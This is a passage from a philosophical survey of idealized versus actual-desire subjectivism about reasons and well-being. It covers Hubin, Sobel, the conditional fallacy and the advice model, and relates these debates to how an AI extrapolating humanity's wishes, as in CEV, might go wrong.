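He seems to be right about cases like these, but they all involve small changes. The visitor learns one fact about restaurants and the child tastes one new food, and each can then easily recognize the new desire as their own. The same people might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent successor quite foreign, and then Enoch's worry about how the ideal advisor connects with the actual person would apply again.

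### Rationales from reason and from the wish to know

Sobel mentions another possible reason to idealize, in the spirit of David Hume. On this view, reason is for finding out what is true. Desires don't describe the world, so they can't be true or false. Reason therefore can't correct them directly, but it can supply the facts on which people form them. When people form desires with complete and accurate information, reason has influenced those desires as much as it can. A theory that gives authority to what people would want if they were more rational then doesn't look ad hoc.

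Sobel sets this rationale aside because he doubts that most subjectivists had it in mind. Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only that they imagine their options accurately. Neither required people to know every truth, although knowing more truths presumably makes a person more ideally rational. Sobel also reports Hallvard Lillehammer's objection that the argument relies on normative notions. Someone who hopes to explain all reasons and values through desires cannot assume that people *ought* to be more rational.

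Hume's view allows for information beyond what people need to predict what their options would be like. But on his view, reason can't show that a well-informed person's basic ends are mistaken. For example, people can use reason to learn that a plan will cause suffering, but not to show that someone who doesn't mind the suffering is wrong.

Sobel quotes Williams's justification to distinguish it from his own. Williams held that every rational deliberator is already motivated by a general interest in being factually informed. This helps answer Enoch, because one of the actual person's own attitudes then supports appealing to their informed attitudes. Sobel had criticized the idea in an earlier article.

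Williams's appeal to people's interest in being informed looks weak, because some people would rather not know whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease. Williams could say that they are to that extent irrational, but then a standard of rationality, rather than their interest in being informed, justifies the idealization. Most people also want information so that they can get what they already care about. They can want to know what is in a glass without wanting their good to depend on whatever a fully informed self would desire.

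However, Williams's justification could apply to more than information. Many people wish they were kinder or more thoughtful, and by the same reasoning this wish might give some authority to what a kinder version of them would want. A person content with how kind they are would have no such reason to listen to a kinder self, so how much idealization this approach allows would differ from person to person.

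### Colour and thin rationality

Jurjako, who compares reasons to colours, adds that accepting a response-dependence theory of colour need not change how anyone checks an object's colour. Someone who used to think that redness was built into objects, and checked whether something was red by looking at it in good light, would go on checking in the same way.

Jurjako also gives a plausible account of why daylight counts as good light for judging colour. He suggests that colour vision evolved because it helped organisms recognize food, mates and members of their own species, and that it does this most reliably in daylight. He doesn't give an equally simple account of the right conditions for judging reasons. He acknowledges in a footnote that human colour vision is mostly uniform, while preferences and styles of reasoning vary much more, but says his argument needs only the structural similarity.

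Tanyi worries that treating reasons like colours might abolish them. Jurjako replies that his revision gives up mind-independent truths about reasons but keeps normativity, because he explains reasons in terms of rationality and doesn't try to reduce rationality to non-normative facts. He uses a thin notion of rationality, close to the one in the behavioural sciences.

Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, broadly agrees with Jurjako about what reasons are but raises a different doubt. He argues that when we revise a practice, we shouldn't destroy our original reasons for taking part in it. People seem to need the concept of a moral reason because some things strike them as mattering regardless of what anyone wants. If nothing does matter in that way, Sun asks why we should keep a revised concept of moral reasons instead of dropping it and relying on reasons that depend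 on our desires. Jurjako thinks it is an open empirical question whether people would lose interest in morality if they learned that nothing matters in that way. He expects that most would not, since shared rules help social creatures live together.

Thin rationality requires people to keep track of relevant information, reflect, and avoid acting or thinking in ways that would defeat their own background concerns. This goes further than Sobel's forecast, since it rules out some incoherence as well as ignorance. Jurjako also allows that reflection may change even desires a person once thought basic.

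Jurjako doesn't expect rational people to converge, though, because their final ends depend partly on their initial motives and on how their lives go. He also doubts that there is a settled fact, before people reflect, about which of their desires should survive, and he says he welcomes this consequence. Supporters of deferral may welcome it less, because if he is right, some of the answers they are waiting for may not exist until people have reflected.

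### Correcting attitudes that cause trouble

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen thinks Sobel's reply is too narrow. At best it justifies one part of an idealized account of what is good for a person, and Kauppinen sees no prospect of extending it to moral or aesthetic value. His own rationale goes back to Hume and Adam Smith. He starts from the trouble people get into, by their own standards, when they act on whatever they happen to feel: ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage, a community where nobody trusts anyone.

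People learn to discount some of their reactions and defer to others in order to avoid certain kinds of trouble. Kauppinen calls a point of view ideal if taking it up most reliably avoids a given kind. Hume noticed that people who judge everything by their own interests and those of their friends constantly contradict one another. They get along better if they judge as an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator would, so this is the ideal point of view for morality. In art the trouble is boredom, and the ideal judge is an experienced critic without prejudices. People who keep frustrating their own long-term interests need to gather information, think about what will satisfy them later and make their desires more coherent.

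There are several ideal points of view, so a person can be admirable from one and not from another. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses very inventively but is mean to her assistants. A good critic would endorse admiring her, but an impartial spectator would not.

Kauppinen can also explain why people trust informed desires. People notice that choices they make in ignorance tend not to satisfy them for long. This explanation doesn't require Enoch's assumption that people are implicitly realists about value.

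His rationale supports more kinds of idealization than Sobel's, including greater coherence, impartiality and sympathy, but only as far as the practical problem requires. If moderately well-informed and sympathetic people can live together in peace, the need to avoid conflict is no reason to ask what they would want after another thousand years of thought. Conflict and boredom count as problems because actual people want to avoid them, so it would be odd to let an idealization justified by people's current desires overturn those desires. Enoch could also ask whether the ideal points of view make anything valuable, or are only good ways of finding out how to satisfy the desires people already have.

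### Cleverer, more coherent and more empathetic selves

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how much its roles in a subjectivist theory can differ. One distinction that matters a great deal for deferral is between correcting a person's understanding of their options and improving the person. Sobel's rationale justifies correcting their understanding, but CEV also involves improving people, so that they think faster and become more like the people they wish to be. Most hopes for what long reflection would achieve also involve improving people.

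Someone who has enjoyed an easy daily crossword for thirty years knows exactly what it is like. A much cleverer version of them would probably find it dull, but the actual person was not mistaken about how enjoyable it was. Extra intelligence would change what doing the crossword is like, so the clever self's boredom is poor evidence about what it offers the actual person. Likewise, if the tester in the ice cream test replaced the taster's palate with a better one instead of cleaning it, she would learn which flavours somebody else likes.

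Sobel's rationale does justify making the idealized self somewhat more intelligent. A person who can't follow the consequences of a complicated plan doesn't have an accurate picture of it, and may need to be quicker or more patient to form one. But the rationale justifies only as much intelligence as a person needs to understand the option, and it doesn't justify deferring to new interests that might come with greater intelligence.

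Coherence raises a different difficulty. Someone might prefer a career in music to one in medicine, medicine to law, and law to music, while knowing exactly what each career would be like. None of these preferences rests on a false picture, so a better forecast wouldn't show which one to give up. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, mentions coherence alongside accurate forecasts as a "procedural" requirement, meaning one that doesn't assume that certain things are worthier of desire than others. But he notes that being procedural isn't enough, since a theory that gave authority to the desires people have on Tuesdays while wearing a hat would be procedural too. He says an acceptable idealization has to reveal what the person genuinely cares about. Making the three preferences coherent might do that, or it might just replace one of the person's concerns.

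Empathy can mean understanding what other people feel or caring about it. The understanding is information, since an accurate picture of a policy that would cause suffering includes some idea of what the suffering is like. Caring is a separate attitude, and a torturer may understand pain very well without it. Yudkowsky's example of racially segregated buses involves both. Some white passengers may have had little idea of what segregation was like for black passengers, and accurate information might have changed their minds. Others knew and approved, and changing their minds might have required making them more sympathetic. But someone who includes greater sympathy in the ideal conditions has already decided that people ought to care more about others.

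Sobel thinks sensible subjectivists should accept that people's attitudes are not a plausible basis for morality, and that their view is most convincing about matters of mere taste. Deferral is about much larger questions, such as what to fill the universe with and whose interests should count. In *On the limits of idealized values*, a key aim of idealizing subjectivism is to make sense of how people can question what they should value and get the answer wrong. Knowing what the options are like prevents only some of these errors. A person who thinks pleasure is the only good could know exactly what life is like for the tiny blissful minds in Muehlhauser and Helm's example, know that the universe would contain nothing else, and still choose that universe. Most supporters of deferral would call this a terrible mistake of the sort they hope waiting will prevent, but the person need not be misinformed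 about anything.

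## Theories that idealize less or not at all

Sobel, Jurjako and Kauppinen try to justify idealizing. Other subjectivists instead give authority to attitudes people actually have. They need to show that this doesn't commit them to telling the man to drink his glass of petrol.

### Correcting means and changing ends

Alfred looks after Doggo, which he believes is a puppy, and wants it to be happy. Doggo is a robot with no consciousness that aliens built to look like a dog, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he found out. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't have it.

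Alfred is wrong about a fact. If he basically wants to make a conscious animal happy, taking Doggo to the park doesn't achieve that, and the truth would help him find something that does. Harriet, by contrast, may not be mistaken about anything. She knows that her colleague would suffer, and the suffering attracts her. More information might not change her desire, so a theory that denies it authority has to reject one of her ends.

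The two kinds of correction can be hard to distinguish. Suppose Alfred has grown attached to Doggo in particular, and doesn't just want some conscious animal to be happy. Then the discovery takes away something he wanted for its own sake. Applying a theory of actual attitudes requires determining which description is true of him, although he may behave the same way in either case until he learns the truth.

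### Basic desires

In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Donald Hubin calls a desire derivative if it depends on a more basic desire together with a belief. For example, someone might want to put money in a vending machine because they want a candy bar and believe the machine will supply one. They may want the candy bar only to satisfy a craving. The chain has to end in a *basic*, or intrinsic, desire for something as an end in itself. In the standard version of Hubin's theory of reasons for acting, people have most reason to do whatever would best satisfy their basic desires.

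Hubin's example is Gil, who wants Gwendolyn's attention. Gil learns that she likes muscular men, sees a body-building course advertised in a comic book, and wants to buy it. The course doesn't work. His desire for the course is derivative, so it gives him no reason to buy it. Hubin adds that Gil himself would want advice on how to become muscular, not on how to do whatever he *thinks* would make him muscular.

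This also handles the petrol case, and Alfred's if what he wants is a happy animal. In each case the theory needs only the person's own basic desires and the facts about how to satisfy them. Though Sobel defends idealization, he concedes that Hubin's approach might match our confident verdicts as well as idealized theories do. So the first horn of Enoch's dilemma is less of a problem than it seemed when the only alternative to idealizing was to count every desire.

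Another reason Hubin avoids idealized desires is that idealizing can interfere with desires that had nothing wrong with them. He imagines a woman who loves the taste of tripe, but who would lose her desire to eat it and want never to eat it again if she were vividly aware of where it comes from. She has no principled objection to eating the lining of an animal's stomach, and is only squeamish. Hubin thinks she has a reason to eat tripe now and no reason not to. Idealizing would destroy a desire that should count, which he calls a "truant", and produce one that shouldn't, which he calls a "counterfeit".

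The tripe case is awkward for Sobel's view that informed desires are more truly about their objects, since coming from a stomach is part of what tripe is. He could reply that an accurate forecast should convey what the meal would be like for her as she would actually eat it, without dwelling on where tripe comes from. That seems reasonable, but it means an idealization can include too much information or present it too vividly, and someone has to decide how much is right.

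Hubin also has trouble with cases where experience seems to show that people wanted the wrong thing for its own sake, like the woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and is disappointed when she does. According to Sobel, Hubin would treat her disappointment as evidence that she never had a basic desire for that marriage, not as what makes this true. Perhaps she wanted companionship, and the sweetheart was a means to it. But people do sometimes want a thing for its own sake and stop wanting it once they have it. If Hubin redescribed every such case as a mistake about means, his theory would fit the cases only because he had adjusted his account of what people wanted.

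Enoch's demand for a rationale applies to Hubin too, although Enoch allows, in a footnote that Sobel quotes, that Hubin may be able to supply one. There does seem to be a good rationale for leaving out derivative desires. Gil wants the course only for the sake of something else. If his desire for it counted separately, it would compete with the desire it is supposed to serve whenever he was wrong about how to satisfy that desire. A subjectivist can exclude derivative desires for this reason without assuming that anything is valuable independently of what Gil wants.

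### What people want and what they say they want

Hubin doesn't think that basing value on people's actual attitudes makes it easy to know. People know their own minds fairly well, but they can describe their basic desires wrongly and even have false beliefs about them. Someone might sincerely deny having a reason to do something because they haven't recognized what they care about.

Suppose a man desperately wants his estranged brother's respect. A skilled psychosurgeon offers, free of charge, to operate on the brother's brain by force so that the brother respects him. The man would probably refuse. In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) says that the offer might make the man realize that he actually desires respect he has earned. Thinking about the case has taught him something about an end he already had, rather than giving him a new one.

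Hubin also discusses W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a magic talisman grants wishes in horrible ways. Mr White wishes for two hundred pounds and gets it because an accident kills his son. He then wishes his son alive again, and what comes to the door seems to be a mangled, partly decayed body. Hubin thinks the two wishes go wrong for different reasons. The first may get Mr White something he wanted, but he loses something he wanted far more. The second gets him nothing he wanted, because "alive again" didn't fully describe what he wanted.

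The second wish is close to Muehlhauser and Helm's worry about a genie that enforces moral principles literally. If people state their basic desires badly, the genie does damage even when those desires are perfectly good. So a subjectivist who gives no authority to idealized selves can still think it dangerous to give a powerful AI a list of what people currently say they want.

### Desires that people disown

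Harriet's desire is harder to deal with, because it may well be basic. One option is to accept that it gives her a reason but say that other reasons outweigh it. Harriet presumably also wants to keep her job and to be a decent person, and these desires may be much stronger. Hubin thinks a heavily outweighed reason is easy to miss, just as a passenger in a speeding boat can't feel whether a weak propeller is pushing against the powerful one.

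He finds this answer less convincing for what he calls *alien* desires, which people feel but do not regard as fully their own. If every basic desire counts in proportion to its strength, an unwilling addict's strong, persistent craving could outweigh everything else, and the addict would have most reason to take the drug. Hubin thinks it more plausible that even a very strong alien desire can provide no reason at all.

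The philosopher Robert Noggle gives priority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly. Hubin considers two similar theories based on a person's values, the concerns by which people define who they are. On the first, only values provide reasons. This excludes the addict's craving as a source of reasons, but it also excludes harmless whims. Hubin imagines walking home in the rain from a formal occasion and wanting to take off his shoes and stomp through the puddles. He doesn't value puddle-stomping, but he seems to have a reason to do it. The same goes for his brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois.

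The second theory, which Hubin prefers, counts every basic desire that doesn't conflict with the person's values. It counts the desire about the puddles, and it excludes Harriet's sadism if she values kindness. Her actual attitudes are enough to explain the exclusion, so nobody has to ask what she would want if she knew more or were a better person.

Enoch makes the same demand of Noggle, and it is harder to meet here than it was for derivative desires. Harriet's desire to be rid of her sadism and her desire to see her colleague suffer are both her attitudes. If the first can silence the second, the theory needs to explain why. Hubin denies that values are simply desires about other desires, but admits he hasn't given a positive account of what they are.

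The natural answer is that people's values represent them better than their cravings do. This seems right about the addict. But Hubin's examples of people with alien desires also include a puritanical preacher who feels lust. Many people would think that the preacher's desires are harmless and his values need correcting. A theory that always favors actual values can't support that judgment. It also gives no grounds for criticizing a contented sadist, who has Harriet's desire and no wish to lose it.

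### Well-being without an idealized self

Hubin writes about reasons for acting, but other philosophers have asked whether subjectivists need to idealize when they explain *well-being*, or how well a person's life is going for them. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarizes his argument that they don't. On his view, subjectivists don't have to equate what benefits people with what they would favour if they were fully informed or fully rational.

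Even in the cases that seem to require idealization, a subjectivist can judge a possible life by the attitudes that the person would have while living it. The person who has never tried pineapple will love it once they try it, without becoming any wiser, and the woman who marries her sweetheart will be unhappy with the marriage while she is in it. These attitudes are hypothetical if the person never lives that life, but they belong to an ordinary person in ordinary conditions rather than to an ideal advisor.

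This approach seems to handle many of the cases that lead people to idealize, but it doesn't obviously handle Alfred, who might happily care for Doggo for the rest of his life without discovering the truth. A subjectivist could say that his desire for a conscious puppy to be happy would remain unsatisfied, whether he knew it or not.

Another common argument for idealizing appeals to *adaptive preferences*, which are desires limited by bad circumstances. A woman whose society has never allowed girls to study may not want an education. If well-being is getting what one wants, she seems to lose nothing by not having one. Many subjectivists would ask instead what she would want if she had formed her preferences freely.

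Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to use conditions such as autonomy to erase or replace adaptive preferences. He also argues that the most natural form of unidealized subjectivism can explain why the well-being of someone who has them should not be limited to satisfying them. If he is right, adaptive preferences count against idealization.

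The woman may love the work she has learned to do and the people she does it with, and these attachments are hers even though she formed them under oppression. A theory that ignored them would imply that she gains nothing when her work and these relationships go well. She may also want things her circumstances deny her, such as more rest or less humiliation. If she did go to school and came to love it, this new attitude would be as real as her old ones, and satisfying it would benefit her.

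However, unless the theory restricts it, the last point also applies to a drug that would make her delighted with a life of servitude, since the drug would give her new attitudes that her circumstances would satisfy completely. Anyone who holds that school would be good for her but the drug would not needs a way to distinguish the two changes. Her present attitudes may help, since the idea of the drug might horrify her. If it doesn't, the subjectivist may have to accept that the drug would be good for her.

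Dorsey argues that subjectivists can't do without idealization, because the central commitment of subjectivism requires it, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. His distinction between the roles that idealization can play helps to show how this could be true. A theorist might use it to replace people's attitudes with better-informed ones, or to work out which attitudes express what they already care about. The case of the man with the estranged brother shows the appeal of the second use. He first stated his desire inaccurately, and careful thought led him to a better statement of the same desire. An idealization that did only this would be much less open to the complaint that it puts a stranger in charge of his good.

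### Whether subjectivism has a core that supports any of this

Dorsey appeals to the heart of subjectivism, Enoch to the concerns behind it, and Sobel to its spirit. They disagree about what follows, but each assumes that some central thought makes subjectivism attractive and that we can use that thought to choose between versions of it. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2022) challenges this assumption, arguing that no statement of subjectivism's core thought justifies the view.

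The obvious reason for accepting subjectivism is Railton's thought that a person's good can't be something they wouldn't care about at all. But a philosopher could accept this and still hold that friendship and knowledge are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, and benefit people only when they care about them. Caring would then be necessary for the benefit, but it wouldn't be what makes friendship or knowledge worth having. To rule this theory out, a subjectivist needs a stronger claim, such as that things benefit people *because* people favour them. But that claim is subjectivism itself, so it can't be the reason for accepting subjectivism.

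Subjectivists could respond that their view needs no core thought, and is justified because it explains more than its rivals with fewer assumptions. That would be a respectable defence, but it would change the argument about idealization. Without a core thought behind the view, subjectivists would have no initial reason to favour either actual or idealized attitudes, and could choose whichever version does best overall, as Enoch would allow.

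### Waiting on behalf of present ends

Much of the case for deferral still holds under theories like Hubin's. People who care about the happiness of conscious creatures need to know which creatures are conscious, or they may spend the future's resources on a great many Doggos. People also need time to discover their basic desires and describe them well enough that a powerful AI won't satisfy them as the monkey's paw would. An AI could help by proposing cases like the psychosurgeon's offer and seeing what people refuse.

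On these theories, a later self who has acquired new ends has no special standing, because a change of ends is not evidence that the earlier ends were mistaken. A white bus passenger who knew what segregation was like, approved of it and felt no conflict about it would therefore have no reason of this kind to defer to his more sympathetic descendants.

People can still choose to defer to a changed self if something they want now supports it. Hubin accepts that existing desires can give someone a reason to develop a new basic desire. A person who wants to become kinder, or who wants their views to keep developing, has this kind of reason to wait. Someone who wants to keep their present religion or way of life may have a reason to prevent the same process. Hubin also thinks that practical reasoning can involve a creative act of self-definition, in which people partly choose which of their desires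 give them reasons. If reflection is partly creative, an AI that predicted its outcome would be predicting a choice nobody has yet made.

Future desires might give people reasons now even if no present desire supports them. A couple expecting their first child may not yet feel the love that will soon lead them to put up with broken nights, but it would be odd if that love gave them no reason to prepare. Lin has explored a theory on which both present and future desires provide reasons now. He points out that people's future desires can depend on what they do now, so the theory needs a rule for which *possible* future desires count. He proposes a solution and extends it to a similar problem for some idealizing theories. The problem is large for deferral, because what people want after a century of reflection could depend on how they spent it. Counting later desires alongside present ones is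 also a much weaker position than holding that later desires reveal what was right from the start.

Lemaire and Lin discuss what is good for a person, and Hubin discusses what it is rational for a person to do, so none of their theories directly settles what an AI should pursue. Hubin says explicitly that his claim about desires is not about the ultimate basis of moral or political reasons. Even for a single person, what is good for them can differ from what it is rational for them to do. Lin argues that if people's reasons depend on their desires, not everyone will always have a reason to do what is good for them, or to act morally. Even if Harriet would benefit a little from her colleague's failure, it would not follow that an AI should arrange it.

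An AI acting for everybody would also affect many beings whose attitudes are too simple to guide it. Lin himself rejects subjectivism about well-being because he thinks nearly all existing versions have implausible implications for newborn infants. A subjectivist about adult well-being could agree with him about infants, but would then need another account of what the AI should do for them.

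## The conditional fallacy and the move from example to advice

Someone could fully answer Enoch's question about why informed attitudes matter and still be wrong about the filmgoer. She has a reason to look up the session times, even though a fully informed version of her wouldn't.

The philosopher Robert Shope named the underlying mistake in a 1978 article, *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. It threatens definitions of this form:

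> p if and only if q would hold were C true.

Here p is the fact that the definition has to capture, C is a condition that may not actually hold, and q is what we would expect to find if C held. The definition fails when C's being true would change whether p is true. Suppose someone says that a room is dark if and only if it would look dark to a person who came in with a lit lamp. The lamp would light the room, so the definition implies that no room is ever dark. In the filmgoer's case, p is that she has a reason to look up the times, C is that she is fully informed, and q is that she wants to look them up. She has the reason now, but if she were fully informed she would have neither the reason nor the want, so the definition wrongly implies that she has no reason now.

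Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, uses the name "naïve subjectivism" for the view that people have a reason to do something if and only if they would be motivated to do it if they were fully informed and fully rational. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, also finds the mistake in the less crude theories of Sidgwick, Brandt and Williams, who all give authority to what the idealized person would be motivated to do.

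Some more important reasons have the same structure as the reason to look up film times. A man who keeps making logical mistakes has a reason to take a course in logic, though his ideal self, who makes no mistakes, would gain nothing from it. Sobel calls such reasons *fragile*, because the process of becoming ideally informed destroys them. His own example is a food with a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once and never want to try again. Someone who has never eaten it has a reason to try it that their ideal self lacks, because the ideal self already knows the taste. Sobel suspects that fragile reasons are common, since anyone would have to change drastically to become ideally informed.

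Idealizing can also produce wants that the actual person has no reason to satisfy. In a case that Sobel takes from James Griffin, a man's informed self has a refined palate and loves an expensive wine. The man himself can't taste the difference between it and a cheap one, so buying the expensive bottle would do him no good.

### The example model and the advice model

In the mid-1990s Michael Smith proposed a way around the problem, using a case from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. A fully rational version of him would calmly walk over and shake the winner's hand.

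On what Smith calls the *example model*, people have reason to do what their ideal selves would do in their place. So the player has a reason to walk over, even though he would lose control and hit his opponent if he got that close. On the *advice model*, people have reason to do what their ideal selves would want them to do *as they actually are*. The player's ideal self knows he is angry and wants him to leave the court and calm down, which is surely the better plan. Similarly, an ideal reasoner can want his muddled counterpart to take the logic course without wanting to take it himself.

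Smith explains the difference with two possible worlds. The idealized person is in the "evaluating" world and forms wishes about the "evaluated" world, where the actual person must act. Condition C holds only in the evaluating world, so it can't change the facts that give the actual person reasons.

The schema for idealizing subjectivism fits either model. "A would favour X" could mean that the idealized A wants X for herself, or that she wants it for the actual, non-idealized A. Railton had already chosen the second reading in 1986, when he appealed to what a person "would want himself to want". Lonnie-Plus can want Lonnie to drink clear fluids without needing them himself.

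Sobel notes that Railton's wording also has a problem. An ideal self might want the actual person to want something only because wanting it has useful side effects. For example, a lonely man's ideal self might want him to care about winning at chess because that would take him to a club where he would make friends. The theory implies that winning would be good for him, when the benefit would actually come from the friends. Sobel suggests asking instead what kind of life the ideal self wants the actual person to have.

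The advice model also needs a rule about which features of the actual person the advisor must accept and which it may correct. *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (Sušnik 2017) quotes R. M. Hare's question about imagining oneself in someone else's shoes: "Are the likes and dislikes part of the shoes or not?" The advisor must take the player's temper as given, or the advice will be useless to him. But if the advisor must take all his desires as given, it must also go along with his desire to hit someone.

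Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, offers a rule that resembles Hubin's distinction between derivative and basic desires. The advisor can correct a derivative desire that rests on a false belief, such as wanting to catch the number 5 bus to the beach when the bus doesn't go there. But the advisor must treat underived desires, such as a sudden craving to be at the beach, as part of the circumstances, along with the limits on what the person can do. This rule handles the bus and the glass of petrol well, but it doesn't clearly handle the squash player, whose wish to hit his opponent may not rest on any reasoning. In that case, the advisor relies on the player's other desires and his lack of self-control.

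### The man who thinks he is James Bond

Robert Johnson argues that the advice model gets these verdicts by giving up something its supporters need. In "Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy" (1999), he imagines a man who wakes up believing he is James Bond. The man's ideal self would advise him to seek medical help, so the advice model implies that he has a reason to do so. But the man can't see that he is ill, so that fact can't move him. His ideal self can't act on it either, having no delusion and no need of a doctor. The man might still go to the hospital, perhaps because he thinks an enemy agent is hiding there, but then he would be acting on a different reason.

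The case seems to violate Williams's requirement that reasons be able to motivate the people who have them, since the man has a reason that no version of him could act on. But that requirement made it natural to look to people's motivations in the first place.

Johnson's objection leaves internalists with a dilemma. If they say that people have reason to do what would motivate their ideal selves, they keep the tie between reasons and motivation but commit the conditional fallacy. Appealing to the ideal self's advice instead avoids the fallacy but loses that tie. In an earlier article, which Tubert quotes, Johnson says that an ideal self's "advising" desire is a wish that somebody else should act, not a desire to do anything, and that it can exist even if nobody, ideal or otherwise, has any motivation to perform the act.

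Sušnik also questions why the advisor must be an ideal version of *me*. If the advice is good because the advisor is well informed and reasons well, a well-informed, impartial stranger would do just as well. But then my reasons no longer seem to come from my own desires, and a realist could accept the advisor as someone who is good at detecting reasons that exist anyway.

### Replies that keep the tie to motivation

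Sušnik thinks Williams can avoid the dilemma because he never appealed to a perfect self. Williams held that a person has a reason to act only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from their existing motivations to the action. Such a route can exist even when something like a false belief or a fit of temper keeps the person from following it. In Sušnik's view, the squash player *does* have a reason to congratulate his opponent, but his anger keeps him from acting on it. The logic student could work out that he needs the course, because people can be bad at abstract logic and still reason well about what to do.

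The reply about the logic student seems right, and Robertson makes a similar point about fragile reasons in general. Someone can know that he lacks some information and go to the library for that reason. Someone who has never tried the food with the peculiar taste can try it because he hears that he would be glad he did. Neither needs full information to be motivated. The reply about the squash player is less convincing. Perhaps he has some reason to shake hands, but a theory should also determine what he should do in the next ten seconds, and for that it has to treat his anger as more than an obstacle.

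Idealizing less makes the conditional fallacy rarer but does not eliminate it. Robertson imagines a woman, Emma, whose brain condition makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly in even a single case. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take the pill, but any version of her who deliberated soundly, even about this one question, would refuse it. Robertson treats the case as an apparent counterexample to Williams's view and leaves open whether Williams could explain it away.

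Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, finds the same problem in a theory that replaces the ideal self with a conversation. Kate Manne argues that people have a reason to do something only if they would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after a wise, well-informed advisor had reasoned with them. Hyun's Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she goes too long without company, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She is lonely now and has a good reason to ring an old friend, but after talking to the advisor she would not want to ring anyone at all. Manne can handle the case of a man who needs to find out what is in his glass, because the imagined conversation can stop before the advisor tells him. Stopping early doesn't help with Ms. Introvert, because even a very short conversation exhausts her.

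Although these cases are contrived, and a theorist might reasonably accept a few odd verdicts about magic pills, they show why it is hard to patch the example model case by case. Williams himself remarked that such problems can always arise in principle as long as the improved person differs at all from the actual one.

Tubert keeps the advice model and tries to restore its connection with motivation. Since the advisor must work with the person's underived desires and actual abilities, the advice always appeals to some motivation the person already has. A woman who wants to reach the beach quickly may not know that the number 5 is the fastest bus, but her existing desire could move her to take it. The advisor must also consider whether the person can recognize and respond to the relevant facts. Tubert thinks advising people to act on considerations they can't respond to is as pointless as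 advising a friend to flap her arms to get to work on time.

This answers Johnson's complaint that the advice model leaves out motivation. It also partly answers Sušnik's question about the stranger. A stranger could give the advice, but only by starting from the desires of the person who needs it, so the reasons still depend on that person.

But it seems to imply, awkwardly, that the more complete the man's delusion that he is James Bond, the less reason he has to get help. If he really can't grasp that he is ill, it seems his advisor would not advise him to seek treatment on that ground, and so he has no such reason to seek it. Sušnik explicitly draws this conclusion on Williams's behalf. He allows that if the man still has many true memories that don't fit with being a spy, he might come to doubt the delusion, and would then have a reason to see a psychiatrist.

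That is tolerable if a claim about someone's reasons is a claim about what reasoning could get him to do. It is hard to accept as a claim about what would be good for him, since a hopelessly deluded man seems to need treatment more than a slightly deluded one. Theories of a person's good need only a weaker tie to motivation. Railton required that a person's good be able to engage him, and the man might be glad of his treatment once it had worked, even though nothing could have persuaded him to ask for it. Johnson's objection is therefore a bigger problem for advice theories of reasons than for advice theories of well-being.

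### Giving up the tie

Sobel accepts that reasons needn't be able to motivate. He thinks subjectivists should hold that people's attitudes determine their reasons, but drop Williams's further claim that people must be able to act on every reason they have. Reasons differ from rationality, which concerns how well people use the information they could reasonably be expected to have. People often say they had a reason all along but had no way of knowing it. If we allow this, a reason may depend on facts that the person couldn't have appreciated without losing the reason.

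Sobel's solution is the cleanest, and it gets the James Bond case right as long as the man's own concerns, such as wanting to be well, support the advice. But it takes away the argument for subjectivism from anyone who accepted the view because they thought reasons must be able to move people. Subjectivists with other grounds for the view lose little, and the solution may even help them answer Enoch, who used the demand that reasons explain behaviour to argue that subjectivists should start from actual attitudes.

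The choice between Tubert and Sobel matters a good deal for deferral. Tubert holds the actual person's basic desires constant and improves only the reasoning that leads from them to action. Such an advisor can correct many mistakes about means, but can't set aside people's ultimate ends on the ground that wiser people would have different ones. Supporters of deferral who hope that reflection will improve those ends need a more independent advisor, and they then have to explain why the advisor's wishes should count for people who might not care about them.

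### Asking enhanced people about unenhanced ones

CEV's formula, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", has the same ambiguity as the schema. It could mean what enhanced humans would want for themselves, or what they would want for humans who remain as they are.

In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's article, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might handle the glass of bleach. It would build a model of how the person makes decisions, replace the person's beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. The modelled person would now choose water. If the AI did the same for the filmgoer, the modelled filmgoer would set off for the cinema at exactly the right moment without checking the times. This doesn't help the real filmgoer unless someone tells her when to leave. Yudkowsky describes the goal as useful advice, and says that extracting coherent advice from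 an accurate model of a messy human mind takes more than supposing that the person knows everything.

The gap between the two questions could be much wider for a whole society. Suppose an AI has to decide whether people must wait a year before making an irreversible change to their own minds. It models enhanced humans who foresee the effects of every change, never act on a passing mood, and think so quickly that a year would feel like many lifetimes. If the AI asks what rule they want to live under, they will reject the waiting period as pointless and unbearably long. But they will probably keep it if asked what rule they want for unenhanced people, because unenhanced people make drastic decisions after a bad week and are poor judges of how they will feel later. An AI that asked only the first question and applied the answer to everyone would remove a protection that unenhanced people need.

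The same problem affects the wish to keep reflecting. People who had already thought everything through would see no point in more discussion, but it doesn't follow that actual people, who haven't, should stop.

The same problem arises for agreements between many people. Contractualists explain right and wrong by the principles that people would accept in some idealized situation. *Contractualism and the Conditional Fallacy* points out that principles suited to that situation can give wrong verdicts in ordinary life. For example, perfectly trustworthy people might agree to do without locks, courts and police. After Jussi Suikkanen raised this difficulty for Nicholas Southwood's version of contractualism, Southwood proposed a version based on Smith's advice model, so that the agreement would be sensitive to certain features of people as they are. An AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes would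 need to do something similar.

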